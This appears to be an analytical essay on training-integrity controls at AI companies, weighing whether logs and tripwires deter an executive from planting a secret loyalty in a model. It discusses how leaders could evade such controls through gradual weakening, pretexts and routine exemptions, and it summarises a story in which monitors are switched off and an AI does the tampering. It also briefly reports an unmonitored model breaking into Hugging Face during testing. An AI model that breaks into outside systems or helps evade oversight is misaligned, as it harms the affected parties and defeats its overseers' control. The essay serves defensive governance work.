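Suppose an engineer values a successful protest at 5 and a failed one at −10. If q is the chance that enough colleagues join in, speaking up is worthwhile when 5q is greater than 10 × (1 − q), which means q must be above two thirds. In a company where everybody objects to an override but nobody knows that the others do, each person might put q at 20 per cent and stay quiet. They would speak up, without changing their minds about the override, if they came to believe that q was above two thirds.

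Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applied this reasoning to governments by modelling the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In his basic model, a ruler needs the support of only one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. If both groups resist a violation, it fails. But each group loses something by resisting, and a group that resists alone will fail, so the ruler can mistreat one group and buy off the other. The groups may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Weingast found that citizens struggle to resolve these differences without some central device, such as a constitution that draws a line everyone recognises. If each group treats any crossing of that line as a threat to itself, the ruler has a reason not to cross it.

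A training-integrity control can give people at an AI company a clear line, so that they can agree when an executive has crossed it. They may disagree about how a model should discuss politics, or whether the chief executive's latest dataset is biased. They can agree much more easily that a change required two signatures and its log entry has only one. An executive may still be able to buy off some of them. If an override hurts the safety team but brings the product team's release forward, the product team may prefer to ignore it.

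Weingast argues that limits on rulers last only when they are self-enforcing, meaning that it is in the ruler's interest to respect them. This is the attempt condition, but p and C now depend on whether the watchers can act together.

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, study a case closer still to that of a chief executive. They ask why dictators set up parties, legislatures and councils that might constrain them. These bodies can't physically stop a dictator, who often controls the police and the army. Dictators govern in secret, so their allies struggle to tell whether the dictator is keeping to their bargain or quietly taking more power. Regular meetings and formal rules make a breach easier to see, and the allies can respond by rebelling. Being able to check also makes mistaken rebellions less likely, because the allies have less reason to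 act on rumours.

Of these theories, this one most directly supports controls that only reveal an override, but it has a strict condition. Boix and Svolik argue that such institutions work only while the allies' threat to rebel is credible, and that they fail or collapse once power within the ruling group becomes too unequal. A chief executive is more constrained than a dictator, since a board can dismiss them and employees can leave for a rival, but a log of overrides is likewise useful only while the people reading it can still hurt the chief executive.

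How people learn of a breach matters as well. A security engineer who gets a private alert learns about the override but nothing about what colleagues think. If the alert instead goes to two whole teams and lists the recipients, everyone on the list knows that the others know. Davidson makes a similar point about military coups, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They seize the radio station and announce that they have won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to look true.

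Making a breach public lets people coordinate, but they may coordinate on accepting it, which can help a chief executive. According to Davidson's account of Singh, a common tactic in coups is to gather the senior officers, tell them that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait. When nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. A chief executive could announce an exemption at a staff meeting in the same way, and each employee would take the others' silence as approval.

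Davidson addresses this weakness by advising employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to expect positive confirmation that nobody has inserted a secret loyalty rather than rely on an absence of bad news. An employee who has told colleagues "I will object if anyone bypasses the second signature" has less to work out if someone does, and so do those colleagues.

### What an honest leader gains

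The argument so far rests on suspicion of the chief executive, which gives an honest chief executive little reason to install the controls. But honest leaders can't easily show they are honest, because a model without a secret loyalty looks much the same from outside as a model with one.

Davidson thinks companies should aim for a product that even people who think the staff are crooks can trust, and he expects this to have commercial value. Once it is widely known that secret loyalties are possible, a government that wants to use AI in its armed forces or other critical systems will want strong assurances, and the developer's word won't be enough. A developer with an intact record of training, including copies that outsiders have held all along, can offer assurance that its rivals may not be able to match.

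Such a record still falls short of proof. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer's leader has ordered a secret loyalty, and that the controls would have exposed such an order 57 per cent of the time. If no such order has been exposed, the customer should lower the estimate to about 2.2 per cent. Controls that were more likely to expose an order would lower it further. Without any controls, the customer would have no reason to lower the estimate from 5 per cent.

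Leaders can gain by making themselves vulnerable, as Myerson (2008) shows in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. He considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them afterwards. The supporters know that the leader, once in power, will be tempted to break the promise, so a leader whom nobody can judge can recruit only limited support. The leader does better by organising the supporters into a court that could bring about the leader's downfall, because this makes the promises believable. A chief executive recruiting cautious researchers or selling to a cautious government is in a similar position.

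Controls also protect an honest leader against false accusations. If a model turns out to favour the developer's chief executive by accident, an intact log is the best available evidence that nobody ordered it. Forethought argues more generally that leaders should support controls because they don't know who will end up with the most powerful AI. Even a powerful executive should prefer rules that would also restrain a rival or a head of state if they had to choose those rules behind a veil of ignorance, before learning their own position.

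These benefits also make the controls harder to remove. A chief executive who has spent years pointing customers to the company's controls can't drop them without making those customers wonder why. This holds only if the customers find out and had asked for the controls in the first place. A buyer who cares only about cost and performance doesn't make the controls any harder to remove.

### Schelling's soldiers, and whether tripwires deter

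The argument for tripwires has a long history in military strategy. In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist and conflict theorist Thomas Schelling considered the Western garrison in Berlin. About 12,000 Allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American, were surrounded by Soviet and East German forces they could not hope to defeat. Schelling asked what these soldiers could do, and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it almost impossible for the United States to stay out, and he thought the Soviet leadership held back because it understood this.

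Unlike that garrison, a training-integrity control is useful for detection, because a secret change to a model's training might otherwise go unseen. A Soviet invasion of Berlin would have been obvious without soldiers there. The strategist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that the purpose of a tripwire was "not to show that an attack has taken place" but to draw in outside powers more firmly than a treaty could. The soldiers' deaths were supposed to commit the United States to act, but an entry in a log doesn't commit anyone to act.

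Even military tripwires may not work. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that forces too small to stop or slow an attack add little to deterrence. They doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably produce a response. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing troops there in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1993. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Leaders who would rather not fight can also calm the public's anger.

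There is little survey evidence on whether attacks on tripwire troops build public support for escalation. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) describes the idea as "largely untested". In the surveys that Reiter and Poast review, respondents disapproved more of a leader who backed down from a threat if soldiers had died, but the research that looked most directly for a tripwire effect found a limited effect or none.

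Reiter and Poast's other objection concerns the fait accompli, in which an attacker wins so quickly that the defender would have to sacrifice too much to reverse the result. Korea is their main example. In March 1949, North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, heard that there might be 20,000, and declined. By September, North Korea estimated that 500 to 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, on the understanding that it would be over before the Americans could respond in strength. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war, but the small force that remained did not prevent it.

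They find similar reasoning in Germany before 1914. German generals largely expected Britain to fight if they invaded Belgium, but went ahead because they thought British troops would arrive too late to matter. Britain had no troops in Belgium, so this isn't a test of a tripwire, but it suggests that even a near-certain response may fail to deter if it comes too slowly.

Archives opened since Schelling wrote contain no sign that Soviet leaders planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had no invasion to deter.

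Much of this applies to AI companies. People who see an override may do nothing, especially if the chief executive has a pretext ready. The chief executive can also create a fait accompli by releasing the altered model, or using it to train its successor, before anyone has worked out what the log entry means. By then, withdrawing the model might disrupt thousands of customers. As with Berlin, a log with no overrides may mean that the controls deterred the chief executive, or that the chief executive never wanted to override them.

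The best reply is that a secret loyalty, unlike an invasion, depends on concealment. North Korean troops could hold Seoul even though the world knew. A secret loyalty is useful largely because people trust the model, so it loses much of its value when customers, auditors and the armed forces learn of it. Exposure therefore removes much of G even if nobody punishes the leader. This reply is weaker if the override's benefits don't depend on secrecy, or if watchers learn that someone broke a rule but not what the change did to the model.

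Responding also does much less harm in a company than in a war. In the cases Reiter and Poast discuss, defenders hesitate because intervening could kill thousands of people. A board that delays a release by a month to examine a dataset loses some revenue, and can reverse its decision if the dataset turns out to be harmless. This makes a board more likely to act than the defenders in the military cases. An individual employee who acts still risks a career, which is one reason to send the record to people whose jobs don't depend on the chief executive.

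Some scholars still defend military tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, argues that under some conditions a small force can commit a defender to respond and so deter a conventional war. In that theory, the commitment comes from nationalism. An AI company has no obvious equivalent, since few people would react to a missing signature as strongly as to a soldier's death. For an override to commit anyone to respond, somebody has to arrange the response beforehand, for example with a rule that any use of emergency access on a model's training automatically brings in an outside auditor.

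Reiter and Poast recommend deploying forces large enough to slow an attack. They think such forces can deter an attack even if they can't defeat it, because delay prevents a fait accompli and gives help time to arrive. Supporters of training-integrity controls could adopt the equivalent for a company, which is a waiting period between an override and a release. Suppose watchers have a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing and understanding a suspicious log entry. Their chance of catching it in time is 5 per cent if the model is released the next day, but 51 per cent if the company has to wait two weeks. The chief executive could override the waiting period as well, but that would be a second irregular act, which would also be logged and need an explanation.

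## The case that leaders weaken the controls before they act

A chief executive can spend months lowering the chance of exposure and make the secret change only once that chance is low. Deterrence depends on the chance being high enough to put a leader off, but the deterrence argument treats it as fixed. If leaders do prepare this way, a tripwire will catch only the hasty ones.

Banerjee and Aarne explain that executives are well placed to weaken security controls before they act because they often have authority to override the controls, can present unusual access as a legitimate business need, and may influence the reviews that are supposed to check their actions. An engineer who collected unusual access over a month would have to explain it to a manager, while a chief executive could explain it to subordinates.

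Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. These precedents are hard to weigh because all three frauds were eventually exposed, and nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that executives' actions are more visible within a company than those of the junior researchers who handle training data every day.

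The objection can be put in the same terms as the deterrence argument. Take a leader who would gain 1 from a hidden override and lose 9 from exposure. If watchers have a 30 per cent chance of learning of the override and acting on it, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9, or −2, so the leader does nothing. Now let the leader try to weaken the controls first. There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody objects, in which case the leader drops the idea and loses 0.1 through embarrassment. Otherwise, the chance of exposure falls to 5 per cent. The whole plan is then worth

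0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9) = 0.38

The leader now expects to gain, even though the penalty for a discovered override hasn't changed, because the leader loses so little if someone objects at the first stage. A chief executive who plants a secret loyalty might go to prison, but one who trims an approval process can say it was slowing the company down. In this example, the plan stops being worthwhile only if the leader would lose at least 2, twice the prize, from an objection at the first stage.

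### A fictional takeover

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published Kastner's story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In the story, a chief executive fears that the government is about to take control of his company, and he wants its AI models to be secretly loyal to him. The company's automated monitors, which are mainly meant to catch spies and hackers, would detect the tampering. He needs someone to switch some of them off and give him access to databases and computing power.

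He spends about a month collecting administrative permissions in case he decides to go ahead. When he does, he uses the recent discovery of foreign spies as a pretext for a supposedly confidential investigation into insider threats, and asks a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams to grant the remaining access discreetly. An unrestricted AI model does the technical work. Each employee helps with a small part and never sees the whole plan.

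The pretext works well because it explains the secrecy as well as the request. An employee who believes there are spies in the company has a good reason not to discuss the investigation with colleagues. This undermines the argument that controls create witnesses. The controls may still force the leader to involve four people, but those people don't realise what they have witnessed. If the cover story cuts each person's chance of reporting from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of any report falls from 34 per cent to about 4 per cent.

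A story can show that a plan is coherent without showing that it is likely. This one assumes that developers can reliably give models the goals they choose but can't reliably check what goals a model has, that one company is far ahead of its rivals, and that its chief executive is power-hungry. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, if AI doesn't take over, at between 2 and 20 per cent, though they describe these figures as guesses.

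Kastner also concludes that better oversight could prevent such a takeover. He attributes the chief executive's success to inadequate monitoring and security, and thinks a sufficiently concerned government would find it easier to stop company insiders from making AI loyal to them than to prevent misaligned AI. He recommends early transparency, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company before models can hide their goals. The company in the story had never made security a priority because it feared slowing its research, so the chief executive had little to dismantle. Governments offer evidence on whether leaders can dismantle stronger checks.

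### Gradual weakening

In gradual weakening, a leader makes a series of small changes to a control, none alarming alone, that together leave it ineffective. Suppose a company's controls give watchers a 60 per cent chance of catching an override and acting on it, and staff would protest against any single change that cut this chance by 10 percentage points. Over two years, the chief executive makes nine changes that each cut it by 6 points. For example, one lets small datasets through with a single signature, and another shortens the time the company keeps its logs. No change is large enough to set off a protest, but together they reduce the chance to 6 per cent, which is low enough to make an override worthwhile for a leader with 1 to gain and 9 to lose.

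Elected leaders have dismantled much stronger checks in this way. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls it "executive aggrandizement" when they weaken the checks on their power one by one through legal channels. One of her main examples is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party won the 2002 election. His government passed more than 500 laws in his first two years in office. In 2004 it revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. A 2010 referendum gave the president power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 the justice minister gained control of the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

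Some of these changes had merit, which made them harder to oppose. Many took power from military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa weakened the legislature while poverty and inequality fell to an unprecedented degree. Similarly, a chief executive who wants to loosen a control will often be right that it wastes researchers' time.

Bermeo also finds that open seizures of power have become rarer. In the 1990s, five elected leaders suspended their countries' constitutions, but between 2000 and 2013 this happened in only one democracy, Niger. Varol (2015), in *Stealth Authoritarianism*, attributes the shift to foreign governments and international organisations, which punished open repression more severely after the Cold War. In response, leaders learned to entrench themselves with the same legal tools that democracies use. By analogy,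 if a tripwire makes open overrides riskier, a chief executive may switch to methods that don't set it off.

The same history partly supports the tripwire view. Bermeo sees the overall trend as a sign of democracy's slow progress, and thinks gradual changes to a limited set of institutions are less likely to end in outright authoritarian rule. Varol considers stealth less harmful than open repression, though possibly more durable. A control that forces a leader to move gradually may therefore do some good even if it can't prevent gradual change.

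Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, show why people may not stop a gradual power grab even when they can see it. In their mathematical model, an incumbent can take repeated steps to make it harder for citizens to remove them. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, explain how the advantage accumulates. The incumbent's chance of staying in office against the voters' will starts at zero, and each step moves it to a random value between its current level and 100 per cent. If each step happened to close a fifth of the remaining gap, the chance would be 49 per cent after three steps and 89 per cent after ten.

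If voters much prefer the incumbent to any likely challenger, they knowingly give up the power to replace the incumbent because it is worth little to them. If they dislike the incumbent so much that they would vote for almost anyone else, the incumbent can stay in office only by backsliding and has no reason to hold back. Democracy is safe from backsliding in this model when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters.

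An admired founder could benefit from the first of these patterns, because directors and staff who think any successor would be worse may watch the controls disappear and accept it. This is a more serious problem for the tripwire view than a missing log entry, since they may accept the change even when the record is complete and they understand it. A chief executive who expects to lose the job anyway would fit the second pattern.

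A leader can also gain by appearing to retreat. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2020) proposes a theory in which citizens judge leaders against a standard that depends on the leaders' own behaviour. A leader who challenges a democratic norm lowers that standard, and can then exceed it by partly backing down. A chief executive might likewise propose to abolish all second signatures and then "compromise" by abolishing them only for small datasets. Staff who would have fought the smaller change on its own may feel that they have won.

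Gradual changes also make it harder for people to act together. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, observe that defenders of democracy often disagree about how urgent the threat is and how to respond. A two-signature rule gives a company's staff the kind of clear line that Weingast described. If the rule has fourteen exceptions, the line is no longer clear, and a leader who uses one of them hasn't broken the rule.

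### Quiet weakening

Leaders can quietly weaken a control without changing its rules. They can cut an audit's budget, or they can let the company grow without adding reviewers. Suppose a company records 200 changes a week to its training data and employs two reviewers, who together can examine 100 of them. If the company grows and the number of changes rises to 2,000 a week, the share they can examine falls from half to 5 per cent. The chief executive can bring this about by turning down a request for more reviewers, which is an ordinary management decision and involves no override or budget cut.

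*Oversight Erosion and Democratic Backsliding* (Yosef, 2026) describes the same problem in parliaments, with most of its examples from Israel. Governments keep the committees that scrutinise them but overload them, and they answer questions late or only in part. Yosef warns that international comparisons can miss this because they often measure whether a parliament has a power rather than whether it uses that power well. An outside assessor could make the same mistake with an AI company by confirming that it has a two-signature rule, a log and an audit team without finding out how many log entries the team reads.

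Yosef also points to incentives. Legislators get attention for introducing bills and speaking in prominent debates, but little credit for slow work that voters rarely see. Engineers who review training data may face similar incentives if their company promotes people for finishing models and not for questioning datasets. Yosef describes parliaments that drift from regular inspection to reacting to crises and news stories. That habit would be particularly bad in a company worried about secret loyalties, since a well-hidden loyalty produces no crisis to prompt an inspection.

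In some cases the control never exists. Forethought imagines a company building an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity, so it refuses only illegal ones. If a leader then told the system to plant a secret loyalty in its successor, it might comply, and the leader would have no refusal to override.

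Most of these outcomes don't require bad intent, so quiet weakening of the controls is weak evidence that a leader is planning an override. A chief executive who is planning one can use the innocent explanations to conceal it.

### Pretext

A pretext makes a harmful exemption look like an ordinary one, and it works better when honest leaders often ask for exemptions too. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much better.

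Suppose 1 per cent of leaders intend to tamper with training, and 90 per cent of those seek an exemption from a control. Let h be the share of honest leaders who seek one. The probability that a leader who seeks an exemption has bad intent is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × h)

| Share of honest leaders who seek an exemption | Probability that a leader who seeks one has bad intent |
|---|---|
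| 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 1% |

In the first row, about 10 honest and 9 dishonest leaders out of 1,000 seek an exemption. A board that investigated all of them would find a problem nearly half the time. In the third row, 198 honest leaders and the same 9 dishonest ones seek an exemption, so the board would have to investigate about 23 cases for each dishonest leader it caught. In the last row, honest leaders seek exemptions as often as dishonest ones, so the board can't learn anything about a leader's honesty from an exemption.

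Routine exemptions therefore destroy the signal a tripwire depends on, and a patient chief executive can make exemptions routine. They could invite every team to apply, approve most applications, and wait a year before using an exemption themselves. The earlier exemptions could all be harmless, and the teams that received them would probably be pleased.

A written reason helps watchers only if a dishonest leader couldn't give the same one. Varol describes a similar difficulty in law. In a country where many people evade tax, prosecutors can charge only the government's critics, and each conviction may be legally correct. The political motive shows up only in the pattern of cases, and that pattern is often hard to establish. Similarly, a leader could request an exemption to fix a real security flaw, and the exemption could still give them the access they wanted.

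Leaders can also defend a change by pointing to others who do the same. When critics attacked Hungary's media law, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán replied that every passage in it corresponded to media law in other EU countries. A chief executive could argue that rival companies manage without a second signature, and might well be right. Varol adds that democracy-promotion programmes aimed at open abuses have given political cover to subtler ones. An audit that covers only forbidden overrides could likewise give cover to a chief executive who obtains an exemption first.

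Employees who would never accept a secret loyalty could still accept the exemption from the controls that makes one possible. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a similar problem in politics, in which a government's reform may open the way to later abuses of the rule of law. Citizens who are unsure of the government's intentions may keep supporting it, and backsliding can follow even though they fundamentally oppose authoritarianism.

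Exemptions may be rare in one company and common in another because of how watchers respond to them. Steimer (2026), in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*, describes a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which governments can differ in this way. If criticism from an oversight body reliably costs leaders their jobs, they avoid even harmless acts that people might mistake for abuse. Such acts become rare, so citizens can learn more from each one. If citizens ignore the criticism, honest leaders have no reason to avoid ambiguous acts, which makes dishonest leaders harder to identify. This second situation sustains itself, so a chief executive who creates it may not have to do much to maintain it.

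Gulotty and Luo also find that oversight bodies can lose credibility by being careful about when they object. Suppose staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that their audit team is biased against the chief executive and would object to every exemption. If a fair team would object to half of all exemptions, an objection raises the staff's estimate of bias to 18 per cent. If a fair team would object to only 5 per cent, an objection raises it to 69 per cent. A chief executive who had spent a year hinting that the auditors were hostile would find it easier to dismiss an important warning.

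### How far a company resembles a state

Leaders can hide rule changes more easily in a company than in a government. Erdoğan and Correa had to pass laws and win votes, so their opponents at least knew what was changing. A chief executive can change many internal rules with a message to a few managers, and has commercial reasons to keep them confidential. Varol lists independent courts, a free press, civil society and opposition politicians among the forces that expose abuses of discretion in democracies. Companies have no opposition party that gains from exposing the leader, and the nearest equivalent may be an ambitious director or a rival executive.

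But a chief executive can't rewrite the laws their company operates under or appoint the judges who apply them. The board and staff can also act far more quickly than voters can remove a president. A chief executive has no electoral mandate, whereas Correa averaged almost 56 per cent of the vote across three elections and could present his changes as the people's choice. The comparison with a state is strongest for a popular founder who controls the board, and much weaker for a hired manager whom the directors already distrust.

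The changes in Turkey took more than a decade, and Correa needed about eight years to get from his constitutional assembly to the abolition of presidential term limits. A chief executive would probably have much less time before the next important model is finished. But a company's controls may be only a year or two old, with few people attached to them, so weakening them may take less time.

### How much foresight and patience a leader needs

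The simplest form of the argument assumes an unusually disciplined leader, who knows well in advance that they may want to tamper with a model, works out which controls would expose them, and keeps their job while weakening those controls. Each change to the controls also creates another chance of discovery. If each of nine changes has a 3 per cent chance of making somebody suspicious enough to investigate, there is about a 24 per cent chance that at least one will. The chance would be higher if the company had ways to make the weakening itself visible.

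This is hard to reconcile with Banerjee and Aarne's view that executives will be most tempted during a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A chief executive who first considers a secret loyalty during such a jump hasn't spent two years preparing for it. If the controls are still intact, the executive must either override them openly or invent an emergency, so the tripwire has a reasonable chance of working.

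However, a leader might weaken the controls without planning to act. An honest chief executive might grant exemptions to keep up with a competitor and leave reviewers' jobs unfilled to save money. A year later, the same person, or a successor, could be tempted to act and find that little remains to expose them. The AI Futures Project scenario comes close to this. Its chief executive needs only a month to prepare because the company had already put speed ahead of security, and he plants the loyalty before deciding whether to use it. This version of the argument requires little foresight or patience from the leader, because ordinary neglect has already weakened most of the controls.

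## Whether weakening a control can itself be made visible

The defenders' main reply is that a company can log changes to its controls as it logs changes to its models. If a chief executive loosens a rule, replaces an approver or grants an exemption, someone monitoring the log can see the change and object before anyone tampers with training.

The watchers would have to object very reliably to deter a leader. In the earlier example, where an objection lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.1, the leader will try to weaken the controls first unless the chance of an objection exceeds 83 per cent. When the leader does try, each objection still stops the attempt.

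### Logging edits and permissions

Google, as described above, treats a change to a service's security rules as a code change that a second person must review. An AI company could do the same with its list of authorised signers, its rules on which datasets need review and its rules on how long it keeps logs. The record of each change would contain the old and new wording and the names of the people who requested and approved it.

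Permissions need to be recorded separately from rules, because the number of people able to bypass a rule can grow from three to thirty while the rule stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's story, the chief executive spends a month collecting administrative permissions. If the board had received a monthly list of new permissions for executives, the directors could have asked why he wanted them.

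A log of rule changes won't reveal a control that is missing for some other reason. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody had to change a rule to leave the model unmonitored, so a log of rule changes might have shown nothing. A list of every model in development, with the controls running on each, would have shown the gap.

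OpenAI has since required a new kind of monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train its most capable models. The monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20 per cent.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

A reviewer who looks only at the latest edit can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose a control covers every sensitive change to training, and the company then edits it ten times, each time removing 5 per cent of the remaining coverage. The control now covers 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, of those changes.

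| Edits so far | Coverage left | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 77% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 40% |

A board that requires an explanation only when a single cut exceeds 10 per cent will never require one. If it also requires one when coverage falls 20 per cent below the baseline, it will do so at the fifth edit, when more than three quarters of the coverage remains.

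The chief executive could get around this by resetting the baseline. If the company resets it after every fourth edit, the measured loss never reaches 20 per cent, but after eight edits a third of the original coverage has gone. Honest companies sometimes need a reset too, since a rule written for datasets that people compile may make little sense once AI systems generate most of the data. The company could keep the old baseline on record beside the new one, and require someone the chief executive doesn't command to agree to each reset.

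How often auditors look also affects what they see. An auditor who compares versions once a year would see the ten edits as a single 40 per cent loss, while one who checks every month would see ten small losses. The annual auditor is more likely to be alarmed but may be too late. Gomez and colleagues consider schedules from annual to continuous, and they expect governance audits to go out of date slowly because governance structures change infrequently. That may not hold for AI companies. Anthropic issued five versions of its main safety policy between February and July 2026.

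Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it discusses noteworthy changes in its safety practices since the previous report. Anthropic also keeps old versions of the policy online, so an outsider can compare the current policy with earlier versions to see changes over a longer period.

Comparing versions of the written rules won't show whether staff still apply them. A company could measure coverage more directly by planting known faulty examples in the training changes it sends for review and counting how many the reviewers catch. The results would be comparable from year to year even if the rules and tools changed, as long as the planted faults stayed about as hard to find.

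### Exemptions that expire

A leader can get a permanent exemption with one decision, but keeping a 30-day exemption for two years takes about 24 renewals, each with a date, a reason and an approver who might refuse. Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose, because it would add entries to the log without anyone making a decision.

The company can also track how many exemptions are in force and what share of training changes were made under one. As the Bayes example showed, an exemption reveals little about a leader's intentions once honest leaders often seek them. The board can use these figures to see when exemptions are becoming that common. If the number in force rises from 4 to 40 in a year, the board has reason to investigate the increase even if every individual request was sensible.

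A falling count of exemptions is harder to interpret. The chief executive could bring it to zero by rewriting the two-signature rule to exclude small datasets, which would then need no exemption. The board would have to read the count alongside the log of rule changes.

### Statements that stop arriving

Of the overrides, ordering a subordinate to sign left the most ordinary-looking record. Regular signed statements could make such an order easier to notice. Each month, the head of data review might declare that they had read every dataset they approved, that nobody had ordered them to approve one, and that the list of exemptions was complete. If they had received such an order, they would have to lie in writing or withhold the statement. Withholding it takes less courage than making an accusation, and it alerts anyone who was expecting the statement.

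Internet companies have used the same idea, known as a "warrant canary", to hint at government orders they are not allowed to disclose. In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit stated that it had never received a secret national-security request for user data. Its next report, in 2016, omitted the statement. Users noticed, but the chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been advised not to comment either way. Users could infer from the omission that something had probably changed, but not what it was.

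A statement can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as forgetfulness. If ten people sign every month and each forgets one month in fifty, a statement will be missing in about two months of the year. Someone has to follow up each time, or the recipients will learn to ignore missing statements.

A chief executive could replace a reluctant signer, narrow the wording or end the statements altogether. Ending them is more conspicuous once outsiders expect them. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman similarly argue that once independent testing of the AI models that governments use becomes standard, shutting out the evaluators would be more visible and cause more backlash.

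### Reasons that someone can check later

Watchers can test a written reason only if it makes a claim that could turn out to be false. "Review slows us down" is hard to test. It is much easier to test "Review delays each change by four days, and dropping the second signature will cut that to one day without letting more faulty data through." The log entry could name someone who will compare the claim with the results after six months.

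A changelog can omit facts that bear on why a control was changed. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive safety evaluations from three months to six. In the policy's changelog, it wrote that the shorter interval made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, a claim outsiders could partly check against later evaluations. The changelog did not mention that the latest evaluations had missed the three-month deadline by three days, which Anthropic disclosed on a separate web page.

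Later checks catch false reasons, but not true ones that hide another purpose.

### Budgets and unfilled posts

Weakening a control through neglect is harder to log than an edit because there may be no decision to record, but the company can still measure the effects. In the example below, the team has four reviewer positions, and each reviewer has 25 hours a week to review.

| Quarter | Changes a week | Reviewers in post | Share of changes reviewed | Average time per review |
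|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 300 | 4 | 100% | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | 100% | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 600 | 2 | 100% | 5 minutes |

The share of changes reviewed stays at 100 per cent, so a board that saw only this figure would think nothing had happened. Review time shows the problem in the second quarter, and vacancies show it in the third. If the reviewers had kept to 30 minutes, they could have covered only 17 per cent of changes by the end of the year, and the drop in the share would have shown the problem instead. The board needs to see all three figures together.

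Reviews can get shorter for a good reason, such as better software. Planted faults can also help check this explanation, since reviewers with better tools should catch at least as many as before.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit their boards or other management bodies to overseeing whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This commitment appears in the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. People above the safety team therefore have to consider its budget, but the company doesn't have to give them figures on vacancies or review time.

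A dispute at OpenAI shows how little outsiders can learn about staffing without such figures. On August 17, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this the next day. Both sides agreed that senior staff in different areas were responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risks, but disagreed about whether this meant the team no longer existed. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The change became public through a newspaper more than two weeks after it reportedly happened, and outsiders still could not tell whether it had weakened the work. Staff numbers from before and after would have been more informative than an argument about whether the team existed.

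### What companies have changed in their safety frameworks

Published safety frameworks are the best public record of AI companies changing their own rules. An edit to one is not evidence of bad intent, because companies learn from experience and correct ambiguous wording, and some edits make a framework stricter. A company that records every change may also look less reliable than one that records none.

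| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below | It added unnecessary complexity |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved persuasion risks out of its framework, and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A sharper focus on specific risks, and the possibility that the wider situation might change |
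| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards | The main threats did not depend on employees stealing models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did | A company that paused alone might leave the least careful to set the pace |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
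| July 2026 | Anthropic | Required full Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, and no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information was highly sensitive, and the company was growing |

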